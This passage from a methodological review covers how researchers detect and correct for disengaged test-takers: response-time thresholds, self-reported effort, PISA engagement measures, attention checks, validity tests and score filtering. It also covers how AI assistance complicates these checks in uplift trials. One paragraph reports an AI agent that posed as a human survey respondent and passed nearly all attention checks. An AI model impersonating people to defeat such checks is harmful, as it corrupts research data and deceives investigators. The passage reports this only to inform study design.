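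The advantage disappears if people who try are right about as often as people who guess, as on a very hard item. The highest value may then separate other groups, such as careful and careless workers. Holopainen and colleagues tried the method on 98 multiple-choice mathematics items from PISA 2022, using the Finnish sample of 10,256 students. They also tried a version that uses the option each student chose, not just whether it was right, and another that splits the times into three groups. The table gives thresholds in seconds for three items that they picked to show each version succeeding where the others failed.

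| Median time on the item | Right or wrong | Option chosen | Three time groups (lower threshold) | Accuracy above chance | Lognormal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 5 | 45 | 132 | none | 6 |
| 58 | 52 | 14 | 51 | 66 | 17 |
| 40 | 102 | 102 | 7 | 159 | none |

Only 5, 6, 7, 14 and 17 seconds are plausible thresholds. A threshold of 102 seconds on an item with a median response time of 40 seconds would class most of the students as guessers. The new method always produces a threshold, whereas the accuracy method produced one for 64 of the 98 items and the mixture method for 68. This advantage is smaller if someone has to choose the sensible threshold from three candidates, because that requires some of the same judgement as visual inspection.

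### Checking that the flagged answers are guesses

However they set the threshold, researchers need some evidence that the answers below it are guesses and not just quick work. Wise and Kuhfeld describe three patterns in the MAP Growth data. Accuracy was markedly lower for answers given faster than anyone could read and understand the item. Stronger students were more likely than weaker students to be right when they took their time, but generally not when they answered rapidly. Rapid guessers also chose options by position instead of content. The second pattern is particularly persuasive because knowing the subject should still help a student who is working quickly.

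These checks are easy to run on any multiple-choice test with enough data. Researchers can compare the accuracy of flagged answers with chance, test whether people who did well on the rest of the test got more of their flagged answers right, and count how often people chose each option. The accuracy check is of little use if the threshold was set using accuracy, so the other two matter more in that case.

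There is also fairly good evidence that RTE measures a person's overall effort. Soland and colleagues, summarising a review by Wise, report a reliability of about 0.97, which means that people who guess on some items tend to guess on others as well. RTE is also related to how much effort people say they made. Its correlation with academic ability is not high, though Soland and colleagues acknowledge some debate about this. In Lindner's study, German pupils with lower cognitive ability started guessing earlier. The high reliability is the least informative of these results, because a habit of working fast would also make someone's RTE consistent across items, even if they tried throughout.

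### How often the thresholds are wrong

A threshold can wrongly flag a genuine answer or miss a disengaged one. A genuine answer can be fast because the person knows the material well, has seen the item before or reads quickly. Where participants may use an AI system, copying its reply can be just as fast. A threshold can also miss people who drift off and guess after a minute, or who read the question, decide it looks like too much work and pick any answer. No threshold can avoid both errors if the response times for genuine and disengaged answers overlap.

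Soland and colleagues carried out the largest comparison of methods, using reading scores from 728,923 pupils in grades 3 to 8 in one US state. The pupils took MAP Growth, an adaptive test that matches questions to each pupil's estimated level. The researchers calculated thresholds for 7,826 items using 10% of the mean time, 30% of the mean time, the accuracy method and a lognormal mixture. They left out the usual ten-second cap so that it would not affect the comparison.

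The percentage rules gave a threshold for every item. The accuracy method failed on nearly a quarter of the items, probably because items matched to a pupil's level are rarely so hard that accuracy falls to chance. The mixture method gave a threshold for 97% of items, but 13% of those thresholds were above 100 seconds. For most items, three groups of response times fitted better than two, and there is no settled view of what the middle group represents.

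The methods flagged very different answers. Thresholds from the accuracy method and the 10% rule were mostly below ten seconds, while those from the mixture and the 30% rule averaged between 20 and 30 seconds. The study cannot give error rates because nobody knew which pupils had really guessed, but the accuracy of the flagged answers is a strong clue to how many were guesses. Almost all the items had four options, so pure guesses would be right about 25% of the time. Answers flagged by the accuracy method were right about that often, as its definition more or less guarantees, and those flagged by the 10% rule were usually close to it. Answers flagged by the mixture and the 30% rule were right about 45% of the time. Pupils on an adaptive test get roughly half of the questions right when they try, so if this last group contained only pure guesses and ordinary attempts, about four in five would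 have to be ordinary attempts.

However, another result supports longer thresholds. Soland and colleagues cite work by Wise and Kuhfeld on pupils who retook a test soon after making little effort on it. Correcting the original scores with the 10% rule removed about a third of the distortion, while longer thresholds, such as 20% or 30% of the mean, removed two thirds or more. Many of the extra answers flagged by the longer thresholds probably fell between rapid guesses and full attempts, coming from pupils who read the question hastily and gave it some thought, but not enough. A longer threshold may be reasonable for finding insufficient effort, provided researchers don't call everything below it a guess.

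To count errors directly, researchers need data in which they know who guessed. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to create such data. The simulations varied the sample size (500 or 2,500), the share of guesses (5% or 10%), item difficulty, how closely speed was related to ability and several other features, giving 4,680 conditions, each repeated 100 times. In 360 of these, nobody guessed. The response times were based on a fast vocabulary test, so a typical genuine answer took 1.8 seconds. A typical guess took either 0.09 seconds, as if the person had not looked at the item, or 0.67 seconds, as if they had glanced at it first.

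The table shows errors as a percentage of all answers when 10% of answers were guesses. "Best possible" is the threshold that someone who knew the truth would choose to minimize errors.

| Method | Early guesses: wrongly flagged | Early guesses: missed | Later guesses: wrongly flagged | Later guesses: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Mixture, cut at the lowest point | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
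| Mixture, equal errors | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Accuracy above chance | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The mixture with a cut at the lowest point made the fewest errors of the three methods. Its thresholds were still 0.09 seconds too early on average, which is a large error when the best threshold is around 0.43 seconds. The accuracy method found a usable threshold in only about four-fifths of these cases, and the figures exclude the rest. It also set thresholds in 14% of cases where nobody had guessed, which the mixtures almost never did. An automated version of visual inspection worked well when it found a threshold, but it found none in nearly every case with later guesses, because the two peaks had merged.

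An error rate of 6.8% is high when only 10% of the answers were guesses, since a researcher who flagged nothing would have had an error rate of 10%. The best of the methods missed two-thirds of the later guesses, and even the best possible threshold missed more than half. When only 5% of answers were guesses, flagging nothing would have given an error rate of 5%, slightly lower than the 5.1% from the mixture with equal errors.

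Part of this comes from how Holopainen and colleagues generated the data. They gave guesses a wide spread of times, so in the harder condition a quarter of the "rapid" guesses were slower than a typical genuine answer. No method based on time could find these guesses, which they acknowledge might be better described as partial engagement. The simulated times are also far shorter than those on most tests, so the ratios matter more than the seconds. A typical genuine answer took about 20 times as long as an early guess and 2.7 times as long as a later one. On a 48-second item, the equivalent guesses would take about 2 and 18 seconds. Thresholds detect the two-second guesses well and the 18-second ones badly, which fits the results from real pupils.

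An earlier study by the same group used real data from the vocabulary test and found error rates of 8.0% to 16.4%, depending on the method. It treated each student's reaction time on a separate task as the shortest time a genuine response could take, so it counted only completely thoughtless guesses as "true" guesses.

Random errors in flagging single answers seldom push an engaged test-taker below an RTE of 0.90. If a method wrongly flags 2% of genuine answers, as the accuracy method did in the simulation, someone who tries on all 40 items has only about one chance in 800 of getting the five flags needed to fall below 0.90. At 5%, the rate for the mixture with equal errors and later guesses, the chance is about one in 20. But real errors are not random. A very fast reader is fast on every item and may fail the cut-off while trying throughout, and someone who guesses slowly and steadily can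 finish with a perfect RTE.

### Choosing a threshold for a particular study

The right balance between the errors depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Soland and colleagues recommend a short threshold, such as 10% of the mean, for alerting a supervisor or invalidating someone's result, since it would be unfair to penalise an efficient test-taker. They suggest that a longer threshold may be preferable for research on group averages. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* used the 10% rule out of caution, because the answers it flagged would probably be genuinely disengaged, even though it would find only some of the disengaged answers.

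Holopainen and colleagues recommend starting with a mixture model. The researcher checks that two groups fit the data better than one, and that the faster group contains a believable share of answers, between 0% and 20%. If so, the researcher uses the model's threshold unless it is above the median time. If the mixture model fails, the researcher tries the accuracy method and checks that very fast answers are correct at about the chance rate. If that fails too, the item has no threshold. This advice is sensible for a test with thousands of takers. But with 100 participants and the 1% guessing rate that Wise and colleagues found, each item would have about one rapid guess, so there would be no early group for a model to find. Small studies will usually have to use a constant threshold or base it on reading time or a percentage of the mean response time.

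In *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, Meyer, Griston and colleagues (2026) describe making many of these choices for the Quantum Computing Conceptual Survey, a 20-item test for university courses. They explain that students often got course credit for taking part, whatever their score, which gave some of them a reason to click through the test. After comparing several methods, they chose a constant threshold of five seconds. They also lowered the RTE cut-off from the usual 0.90 to 0.80, partly because students could leave the page and come back, which made the times less reliable than those from a supervised sitting. A student therefore had to make at least five rapid guesses to be excluded, instead of three.

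The filter removed 6.5% of the sufficiently complete responses, or roughly 50 students, and left 777. Both decisions favour keeping students. Five seconds is short for a question about a quantum circuit, so a student who guessed after looking at each diagram for eight seconds would have an RTE of 1.0. Leaving the page can only lengthen the recorded time, which can hide a rapid guess. The 6.5% is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate the share of disengaged students. It also leaves out students who gave up early, because Meyer and colleagues had already dropped those who saw no more than three-quarters of the items or answered fewer than half.

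## Finding disengagement in long, open-ended and AI-assisted tasks

Response-time thresholds suit tests made up of short multiple-choice questions, but are little use for tasks that last hours or weeks. Suppose a volunteer spends a month in a laboratory trying to get bacteria to produce a protein, and fails. She may have worked hard at a task beyond her ability, or she may have given up in the second week and kept attending for the fee. Her failure doesn't show which, and the task has no quick questions whose response times could help. Researchers have to rely on what participants say about their effort, what they did, and how they handled small checks within the task. Most of these signs are weaker evidence than a very fast answer to a long question, and several become even weaker when half of the participants have an AI system.

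### Asking people how hard they tried

Asking students how hard they tried is easy and works for any task. Besides the Student Opinion Scale, the best-known example is PISA's "effort thermometer", which students see at the end of the two-hour test. They imagine a situation important enough to them that they would try as hard as they could, and treat that effort as 10. They then rate their effort on the PISA test and the effort they would have made if it had counted towards their school marks. According to the OECD's *Annex A8. How much effort did students invest in the PISA test?*, which covers PISA 2018, students in OECD countries gave average ratings of about 8 for the actual test and 9 for one that counted, and 68% rated their effort lower on the actual test.

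The second question seems to allow for differences in how people use the scale, since someone who never gives a 10 will avoid it both times, but the OECD also describes a German experiment by Baumert and Demmrich (2001) that casts doubt on it. Students took a PISA-based mathematics test either under the usual conditions or with the promise of feedback, money or a grade. Neither effort nor scores differed between the groups. Yet students in every group said they would have tried harder under any of the other conditions, so even those working for a grade thought they would have tried harder without one. Perhaps students understate their effort so that they can blame wrong answers on not trying rather than on a lack of ability.

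People also overstate their effort, because saying "I tried" is the polite answer. Henriques and colleagues add that some put no more effort into the questionnaire than into the test. The disengaged participants a researcher wants to find are therefore the least likely to answer the questionnaire carefully.

A single rating at the end also cannot show when someone stopped trying, which matters more for a four-week project than for a one-hour test. In a dissertation on interactive problem-solving tests, Csanyi addressed this by placing effort questions within the test and tracking time and the number of interactions. In a long trial, one effort question at the end of each session would serve the same purpose.

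A meta-analysis by Silm, Pedaste and Täht (2020) compared self-reports with response times as predictors of test scores. Response time effort (RTE) had a correlation of 0.72 with scores, while self-reports, mostly from the Student Opinion Scale, had a correlation of about 0.3. These correlations imply that RTE accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores and self-reports for about a tenth.

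This is weaker evidence for response times than it appears. Rapid guesses are usually wrong, so RTE and the test score partly count the same responses. Any measure that picks up ability will also predict scores well. A second test of the same subject would probably predict them better than RTE or self-reports, even though it isn't a measure of effort. *Is trying harder enough* identified a related problem with self-reports, which is that people rate their effort partly by how well they think they did.

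Self-reported effort and RTE do not agree well. Akhtar and Firdiyanti (2023), in *Test-taking motivation and performance*, gave a low-stakes reasoning test to 1,614 people and found a correlation of 0.28 between the two measures. How well people expected to do was the best predictor of self-reported effort, while test anxiety was the best predictor of RTE. Akhtar and Firdiyanti recommend RTE for filtering out unmotivated test-takers. *Test-taking motivation in low-stakes and high-stakes testing contexts* (2022) is more favorable to self-reports and concludes that the two measures describe different parts of motivation. That seems right, since someone who reads every question but never checks her arithmetic might rate her effort as middling and still have a perfect RTE of 1.

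### Seven measures that barely agree

*Developing measures of engagement in PISA* (Buchholz, Cignetti and Piacentini, 2022) is the largest comparison of effort measures, covering seven measures and 612,004 students from PISA 2018. Two measures were self-reports, the effort thermometer and a short scale about working habits. Three came from the questionnaire that students fill in after the test: how many questions they left blank, how often they gave the same response to every statement in a set, and how far their answers to related statements contradicted each other. The last two came from the test itself and were the share of questions on which a student spent less than five seconds and the drop in performance from the beginning of the test to the end.

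The seven measures did not seem to measure the same thing. Of the 21 correlations between pairs of measures, 19 were between −0.06 and 0.16, so students who looked disengaged on one measure were usually little or no more likely to look disengaged on another. The correlation between the thermometer and rapid guessing was 0.12. If both had bell-shaped distributions and a researcher flagged the worst 10% of students on each, only about one in seven students flagged on one would also be flagged on the other. Whether a student counts as disengaged therefore depends mostly on which measure the researcher picked.

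The strongest correlation, −0.49, was between giving identical answers and giving inconsistent ones. This makes sense because a student who ticks the same box all the way down is usually very consistent. A researcher who used only the inconsistency measure would therefore rate many of these students as unusually engaged.

Some measures may be useful despite the low agreement between them. A drop in performance is a noisy measure for one student who has answered a few dozen questions, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Disengagement may also take several forms that seldom occur together.

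The one encouraging result was a correlation of 0.32 between rapid guessing on the test and leaving questionnaire items blank. Buchholz and colleagues suggest that future work on PISA should focus on these two measures, partly because an engaged student would have little apparent reason to do either. The link is informative because the two behaviours happened at different times and on different material. It suggests that researchers running long trials should pay attention to unfinished forms and missing diary entries, although a pattern among 15-year-olds may not hold for adults in a laboratory.

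### Counting clicks, gaps and hours

Written answers are the closest thing in ordinary testing to an open-ended task. RTE was designed for questions with answer options, so Wise and Gao (2017) extended it to written answers in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, their measure also counts quickly skipped questions and quickly typed token answers, such as "don't know". They kept the 10% rule and its ten-second cap, and found that the written answers they flagged were almost always wrong.

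Computers can also count a person's clicks, key presses and drags. Ivanova and Michaelides (2023), in *Measuring Test-Taking Effort on Constructed-Response Items with Item Response Time*, tested whether adding this count to response time improves the measurement of effort. They used 44 written-answer reading items from the Spanish sample of PISA 2018, which included some schools where students plainly had not tried. They flagged an answer if the student's response time or number of actions was less than 10% of the item's average, and also tried combining the two measures. They judged each method by whether flagged answers were nearly always wrong, whether they revealed little about the student's reading ability, and how they related to missing answers.

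Ivanova and Michaelides expected a combination of response time and action count to work best, but they found response time alone more valid than the action count, which flagged more answers and probably misclassified more of them. For example, if the average answer takes 150 key presses, the threshold is 15, and a student who reads the whole passage carefully and types "in 1998" would fall below it. Requiring both a short time and few actions gave much the same results as time alone. The action count would probably do even worse on a planning task, where most of the work is reading and thinking.

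Ivanova and Michaelides cite work by Goldhammer and others in which success was higher with moderate activity than with low activity, but did not keep rising with further activity. In *Within-item response processes as indicators of test-taking effort and motivation*, Lundgren and Eklöf (2021) used patterns of actions, rather than a simple count, to sort people who took a computer-based problem-solving task into four groups, including ones they described as high, medium and low effort. They then examined how the groups related to test scores and self-reported effort. This method uses more of the record than a count does, but researchers still have to label the groups, and a group that did little may include people who were stuck.

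Skipped steps and unfinished work can reveal a participant who sat in front of the task for an hour and did nothing, whom a minimum time requirement would miss, but low ability can also lead to skipped or unfinished work. Quitting is less ambiguous, because someone who has left is no longer trying. However, participants may leave because of illness or a new job. A trial that records only how many people dropped out loses much of the information, so it is worth recording when and why each person left.

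Checks for long gaps in activity are meant to detect people whose attention has wandered. Yildirim-Erbasli and Bulut (2021), in *The impact of students' test-taking effort on growth estimates*, flagged unusually slow responses as well as rapid guesses in the reading tests of 7,602 young American pupils. But a computer records nothing when someone makes notes on paper, thinks with their eyes closed or chats to a neighbour. Buchholz and colleagues point out that eye-tracking does not solve this, because it also follows only what happens on the screen. A gap is a sign of disengagement only if the person had something to do, and in a laboratory much of the idle time is part of the work because cultures take a night to grow.

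The evidence for total time is better than for most of these signs, at least for tests. In one experiment, people who had just sat the GRE, the admission test for American graduate schools, volunteered to take a further section that didn't count. The time they spent on it strongly predicted how far their score fell below their real one. The shortfall almost disappeared among those who used at least a third of the time allowed. According to *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students*, most people matched their high-stakes performance with little effort. This validation is unusually direct because each person's GRE score showed what they could do when they cared. The results suggest that a fairly low minimum time may be enough to find the people whose scores are badly wrong. But the volunteers were well-practised test-takers on familiar material, and a third of the allotted time may be far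 too little for a novice in a laboratory.

### Getting worse as the task goes on

A student's knowledge hardly changes over a two-hour test, so if her accuracy falls on equally hard questions, reduced effort is the obvious candidate. Borgonovi and Biecek (2016) used this reasoning to compare countries' "academic endurance" in PISA 2012. Different students got the same questions in different positions, so the researchers could compare performance in the first and third quarters of the test without confusing question difficulty with fatigue. Debeer and colleagues (2014), among others, showed that individual students also differ in how well they keep up their performance.

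Buchholz and colleagues estimated the decline for each student with a model that amounts to

*y* = *a* + *bQ* + (item effect) + (booklet effect) + error

Here *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *Q* runs from 0 for the first question to 1 for the last. *a* is the student's starting level, and *b* is the change in that level over the whole test. A student with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.1 gets about 60% of questions of average difficulty right at the start and 50% at the end.

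If disengagement is measured by how much performance declines during a test, someone who guesses from the first question onwards will look steady because their performance has little room to decline, while someone who tries throughout but gets tired will look disengaged. The OECD's figures suggest that the measure captures something real but not quite effort. In its 2018 annex, countries' declines had a correlation of 0.65 with those from 2015, but were only weakly related to how many students said they had held back.

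PISA 2025 also casts doubt on whether the decline reflects a general ability to keep going. If it did, countries with a large drop in one subject should have a large drop in the others. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles*, published in September 2026, found that students who took reading in the second hour scored over 10 points lower on average than those who took it in the first, but the differences between countries were not strongly related across subjects. This may be because performance depends on what students did in the previous hour, which for some was a hard mathematics test.

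*Student characteristics and effort during test taking* (2024) analysed 13,791 Dutch ninth-graders, measuring separately whether students tried at all and how long they took when they did. Effort fell at different rates in different groups of students, so making a test longer can change the measured gap between them.

This method is difficult to transfer to an open-ended task because the later stages usually differ from the earlier ones and are often harder. Participants also learn as they go. The closest substitute would be a short standard exercise that participants repeat at intervals, in different versions given in random order. Even then, improvement from practice could hide a fall in effort.

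### Checks within the task

Online surveys often include an attention check, a question that anyone who reads it will get right. A typical one tells the reader to choose "strongly disagree" regardless of their opinion. A more demanding version hides the instruction in a long paragraph, where skimmers will miss it. Both versions detect inattention only at one moment, and they miss people who read everything but don't attempt the hard part, which is probably the more common problem in a long task.

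PISA 2018 included something similar in its reading-fluency section. Students saw 21 or 22 sentences in quick succession and had to say whether each made sense. Some did not, such as "The window sang the song loudly". Only 1.5% of students in OECD countries gave the same answer to every sentence, and among students who did well on the next part of the test, 0.5% did so. The OECD allows that a few students may have misread the instructions or found a meaning in the nonsense. But it is hard to explain the pattern that way for good readers.

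Answers that look random are harder to interpret than identical ones. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measured how evenly a class spreads its wrong answers:

*D′* = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and *p*ᵢ is the share of wrong answers that went to option *i*. If students spread their mistakes evenly over four wrong options, *D′* is 4, and if they all choose the same one, it is 1. Diener and colleagues applied this to an established 47-question mechanics test that 48 physics students in Botswana took in one year and 206 in the next. It was voluntary, anonymous and did not count towards their marks. Scores were very low. Diener and colleagues argue that disengaged students can produce answers that look like random guesses even when the questions are sound.

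They had no separate measure of engagement, however, so they did not test this interpretation. On seven of the hardest questions, those where wrong answers were most concentrated, about 80% of the wrong answers matched a misconception documented in earlier research. Many students were evidently thinking about the physics and getting it wrong. An even spread of mistakes doesn't prove guessing either, since several wrong options may each be tempting. Guessers also don't spread their answers evenly, since those among Wise and Kuhfeld's pupils preferred the middle options.

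*Identifying low test-taking effort during low-stakes tests* raises a similar objection to statistical methods that flag improbable patterns of right and wrong answers. People who learned the subject differently may find different questions easy, and so produce an improbable pattern even when they are trying hard.

Neuropsychologists have considered deliberate and careless failure for longer than most researchers, because patients may gain compensation or avoid prosecution if they seem impaired. They use performance validity tests, which look demanding but are easy enough that most people with real impairments pass. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the patient sees 50 line drawings, then has to pick each one from a pair in which the other drawing is new. Most people with mild or moderate memory problems get nearly all 50 right on the second attempt, and a score below 45 is usually counted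 as a fail.

A low score can reflect either random guessing or deliberate failure. Someone who picks at random will get about 25, which is far below the cut-off of 45 but does not show any wish to fail. Guessing produces a score of 18 or less only about 3% of the time, so a score that low points to deliberate failure. A researcher who wants to find people who aren't trying needs to use the cut-off of 45, because waiting for scores below chance would miss nearly all of them.

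The cut-off produces false positives, since someone with severe dementia can fail while doing their best. Test developers usually aim to wrongly flag no more than 10% of genuine patients, but even this can be too many when few people are faking or disengaged. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 participants are disengaged, and a check catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 60 disengaged people and 90 engaged ones, so most of the people it flags were trying. More checks make this worse if failing any one counts. With five independent checks, each wrongly flagging 10%, an engaged person has a 41% chance of failing at least one but only an 8% chance of failing two or more. This is why neuropsychologists often want at least two failures before they doubt a result. In practice the same people tend to fail several checks, so the real figures will differ.

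More recently, language models have become able to pass attention checks. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online surveys while posing as a person with a consistent background. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks and also coped with puzzles meant to expose software. Workers were already using chatbots in 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and the text, that between 33% and 46% had used one. A correct response to an attention check no longer shows that a person read the question, so remote studies that forbid AI to some participants cannot rely on such checks to confirm that the participants are doing the work.

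### A sign must mean the same in both arms

Uplift trials make all of this harder because the AI changes what engaged work looks like. A sign of disengagement is safe for comparing the arms only if an engaged person is equally likely to trigger it in either arm, and a disengaged person is too:

P(flag | engaged, AI) = P(flag | engaged, no AI)

P(flag | disengaged, AI) = P(flag | disengaged, no AI)

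The arms can meet these conditions with different numbers of flags. If people with an AI system are less likely to give up, fewer of them should be flagged, and researchers can learn something about the AI from the difference. The problem arises when a flag means something different in one arm than in the other.

Suppose a trial asks participants to write a technical plan, and each of its two arms, one with only the internet and one with an AI chatbot, has 90 engaged and 10 disengaged people. People in the internet-only arm take three hours on average, so the researchers flag anyone who finishes in less than 10% of that, or 18 minutes. This cutoff flags six of the ten disengaged people in each arm and no engaged people in the internet-only arm. But it also flags 25 engaged people in the AI arm who get a good draft from the chatbot, check it and submit it within 18 minutes. The AI arm ends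 up with 31 flags and the internet-only arm with six, although both have the same number of disengaged people. Fast experts are also wrongly flagged on ordinary tests, but random assignment should spread them across both arms, whereas only one arm has the AI.

Calculating a separate threshold for each arm does not necessarily help. If the AI arm averages 30 minutes, a 10% threshold is three minutes. This no longer flags the 25 engaged people, but it also misses anyone who pastes in the task, copies the first reply without reading it and leaves after four minutes.

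Most of the other signs run into similar trouble:

| Sign | Usual reading without AI | What else it may mean with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-reported effort | The person held back | The task needed less effort |
| Few clicks or key presses | The person did little work | The person pasted in a good answer |
| Long idle periods | Attention wandered | The person was reading a long reply or waiting for an agent to finish |
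| No blank answers | The person attempted everything | The AI filled in the parts the person ignored |
| Steady performance | The person kept trying | The AI kept answers accurate after the person stopped checking them |
| Passing an attention check | The person read the question | The AI read it |
| Leaving early | The person gave up | The person had finished |

Self-reports of effort could be wrong in both directions. Participants may report little effort because the chatbot did the work, or rate their effort higher because the chatbot produced a good result. These errors may not cancel out. It might help to ask participants whether they stopped before they had done everything they could with the tools they had. This is closer to what researchers need to know in a trial, though people could still misreport it.

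Judging answers by accuracy as well as speed can break the rule too. According to Politis' *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus*, the OECD counted a response in PISA 2025 as "rushed" only if it was both wrong and much faster than expected. This is sensible for a school test because it avoids flagging students who answer quickly because they know the answer. In an uplift trial, someone who carelessly copies the first thing they find would often be wrong with a search engine and right with a strong AI model. The same behaviour would then count as rushed in the search engine arm but not in the AI arm.

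Pasting the whole task into a chatbot is perhaps the hardest behaviour to interpret. One participant may do it because she wants to leave, and another because he has found that the model does this kind of task well, but the logs may show a single message in both cases. Later edits, follow-up questions and attempts to check the answer against another source all suggest engagement, but their absence is weak evidence of disengagement if the first reply was good. The internet-only arm has no equivalent records, so these can help researchers understand how people used the AI but not compare effort between the arms.

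Leaving early comes closest to meeting the rule, provided that researchers distinguish people who finished from people who gave up. Missing a scheduled session or failing to return a form unrelated to the task should also mean much the same in both arms. So should anything researchers measure before assigning participants, such as effort on a short pretest, because nobody has the AI yet. But a pretest can't identify people who lose interest in the third week.

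After the task, researchers could also take away all devices, including access to the AI, and ask ten easy two-option questions about what the participant submitted, such as which of two steps came first. This borrows the logic of a performance validity test. Someone who read their own submission should get nearly all of the questions right, while someone who copied it unread would be guessing and would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. The questions would have to be very easy because people who built a plan by hand will probably remember more of it than people who carefully checked a chatbot's draft. With a harder quiz, researchers would mistake that difference for a lack of effort.

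Researchers can run a pilot to test whether any such check works equally well in both arms. Neuropsychologists often validate their tests by asking healthy volunteers to fake an impairment. Similarly, trial designers could randomly choose some people in each arm to do as little as they can get away with, and pay the others well for good results. They could then compare how often the check flags each of the four groups. Acting lazy on request isn't quite the same as being bored, so the pilot would provide better evidence about false positives than about how many disengaged people the check will miss. The pilot would also need to be fairly large, because if the check flags 5 out of 50 well-paid participants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

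## Correcting test scores for disengaged responses

After flagging disengaged responses, researchers can drop the people who guessed too often, drop only the guesses, or fit a statistical model that allows for guessing. The simplest correction takes a minute in a spreadsheet, while the most complex can take a day to compute. All of them depend on assumptions about who guesses and on which items. If these are wrong, a corrected score can be less accurate than the original. Most also need a test with many separate items, because on a single long task researchers can only keep or drop a person's whole result.

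### Dropping disengaged people

Examinee filtering removes everyone whose response time effort (RTE) is below a cut-off, usually 0.90, and scores the rest as normal. It is easy to explain, and it removes slow, careless answers from the same people, which a time threshold would miss. But it discards useful data and leaves some guesses in. With a cut-off of 0.90, someone who makes five rapid guesses in 40 items is removed along with their 35 useful answers, while someone who makes three stays in and has those guesses scored. *To What Degree Does Rapid Guessing Distort Aggregated Test Scores*, a meta-analysis by Rios, Deng and Ihlenfeldt (2022), reports that filtering can remove as much as a quarter of a sample.

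A bigger problem is that removing disengaged test-takers gives an accurate group average only if they are as able, on average, as those who remain. Suppose half of 1,000 students would get 80% on a four-option test if they tried, and the other half would get 50%, so the true average is 65%. Now 25 of the stronger students and 125 of the weaker ones guess on a quarter of the items. Their guesses lower the average to 63.9%, which is 1.1 points too low. Removing all 150 students raises it to 66.8%, which is 1.8 points too high, because 475 strong students remain but only 375 weak ones.

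Filtering out disengaged examinees will usually make a group look more able than it is, because most of the evidence, including Lindner's findings on German pupils, suggests that less able people disengage more. If stronger students guessed more, filtering would make the group look less able than it is.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Careless Responding on Aggregated-Scores*, Rios, Guo and colleagues (2017) used simulated tests with known true averages to measure how guessing and filtering affect the average score. Guesses could lower the average by 0.20 standard deviations when they made up only about 6% of answers. When ability was related to guessing, removing disengaged people could, in the worst case, raise the average 0.42 standard deviations above its true value, about twice the error that filtering was meant to correct. Removing only the guesses gave a more accurate average.

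A researcher who has another measure of ability, such as school grades or admission test scores, can check whether the people removed for low effort resemble the people kept. A low-stakes pretest is less useful because the same people may have guessed on it.

### Dropping only the guesses

Response filtering keeps every test taker but removes the answers flagged as rapid guesses. Suppose a student takes a test of 40 four-option items, tries on 30 and guesses on the other ten. If she gets 70% of the 30 right, which is 21, and about 2.5 of the guesses, her raw score is 23.5 out of 40, or about 59%. Response filtering removes the ten guesses and gives her 21 out of 30, or 70%.

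Marking the guesses as wrong would give her 21 out of 40, or 52.5%, which is worse than leaving the score alone because it treats every question she didn't read as one she couldn't answer.

The 70% is correct if she would have done equally well on the items she guessed on. But suppose those were the ten hardest items, and she would have got only four of them right by trying. With full effort she would have scored 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The raw score is then 4 points too low and the filtered score is 7.5 points too high. The filtered score overstates her ability because it is based on only the 30 easier items, while other people's scores are based on all 40.

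This can easily happen in practice. Test-takers guess rapidly more often on items with a lot of text and on items late in a test, which test designers often make harder. A time threshold that is too long adds to the problem by removing hurried but genuine attempts, which are wrong more often than careful ones.

Dropping answers also makes a score less precise. With 30 usable items and 70% correct, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±16 points. The correction from 59% to 70% is smaller than that margin. It may still be worth making because the bias from disengaged responses doesn't average out across thousands of students, but one student's corrected percentage is only a rough estimate.

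### Effort-moderated scoring

Item response theory (IRT) can allow for the difficulty of the items a person skipped. An IRT model places people and items on one scale and gives the probability that a person of a certain ability will answer a certain item correctly. Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, adapted this to rapid guessing by letting ability affect only the answers that show solution behaviour:

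*P*ᵢⱼ(*θ*ᵢ) = *SB*ᵢⱼ × *P*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ) + (1 − *SB*ᵢⱼ) × 1/*k*ⱼ

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that person *i* answers item *j* correctly, and *θ*ᵢ is the person's ability. *SB*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer took at least as long as the item's response-time threshold and 0 if it was a rapid guess. *k*ⱼ is the number of answer options. *P*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ) is the ordinary IRT probability, for which Wise and DeMars used the three-parameter model:

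*P*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ) = *c*ⱼ + (1 − *c*ⱼ) / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

In the effort-moderated formula, *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is its discrimination (how sharply the chance of success rises with ability), and *c*ⱼ is the chance that a person of very low ability gets the item right. If *SB*ᵢⱼ is 1, the second half of the formula disappears and the ordinary model applies. If *SB*ᵢⱼ is 0, the probability of a correct answer is 1/*k*ⱼ for everyone, or 25% with four options.

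The chance term does not contain *θ*ᵢ, so a rapid guess is equally likely to be correct at every level of ability and provides no information about the person's ability. Once the item difficulties are known, effort-moderated scoring therefore gives the same estimate as deleting the guesses and running an ordinary IRT model. Unlike the simple filtered percentage, this estimate accounts for how hard the remaining items were.

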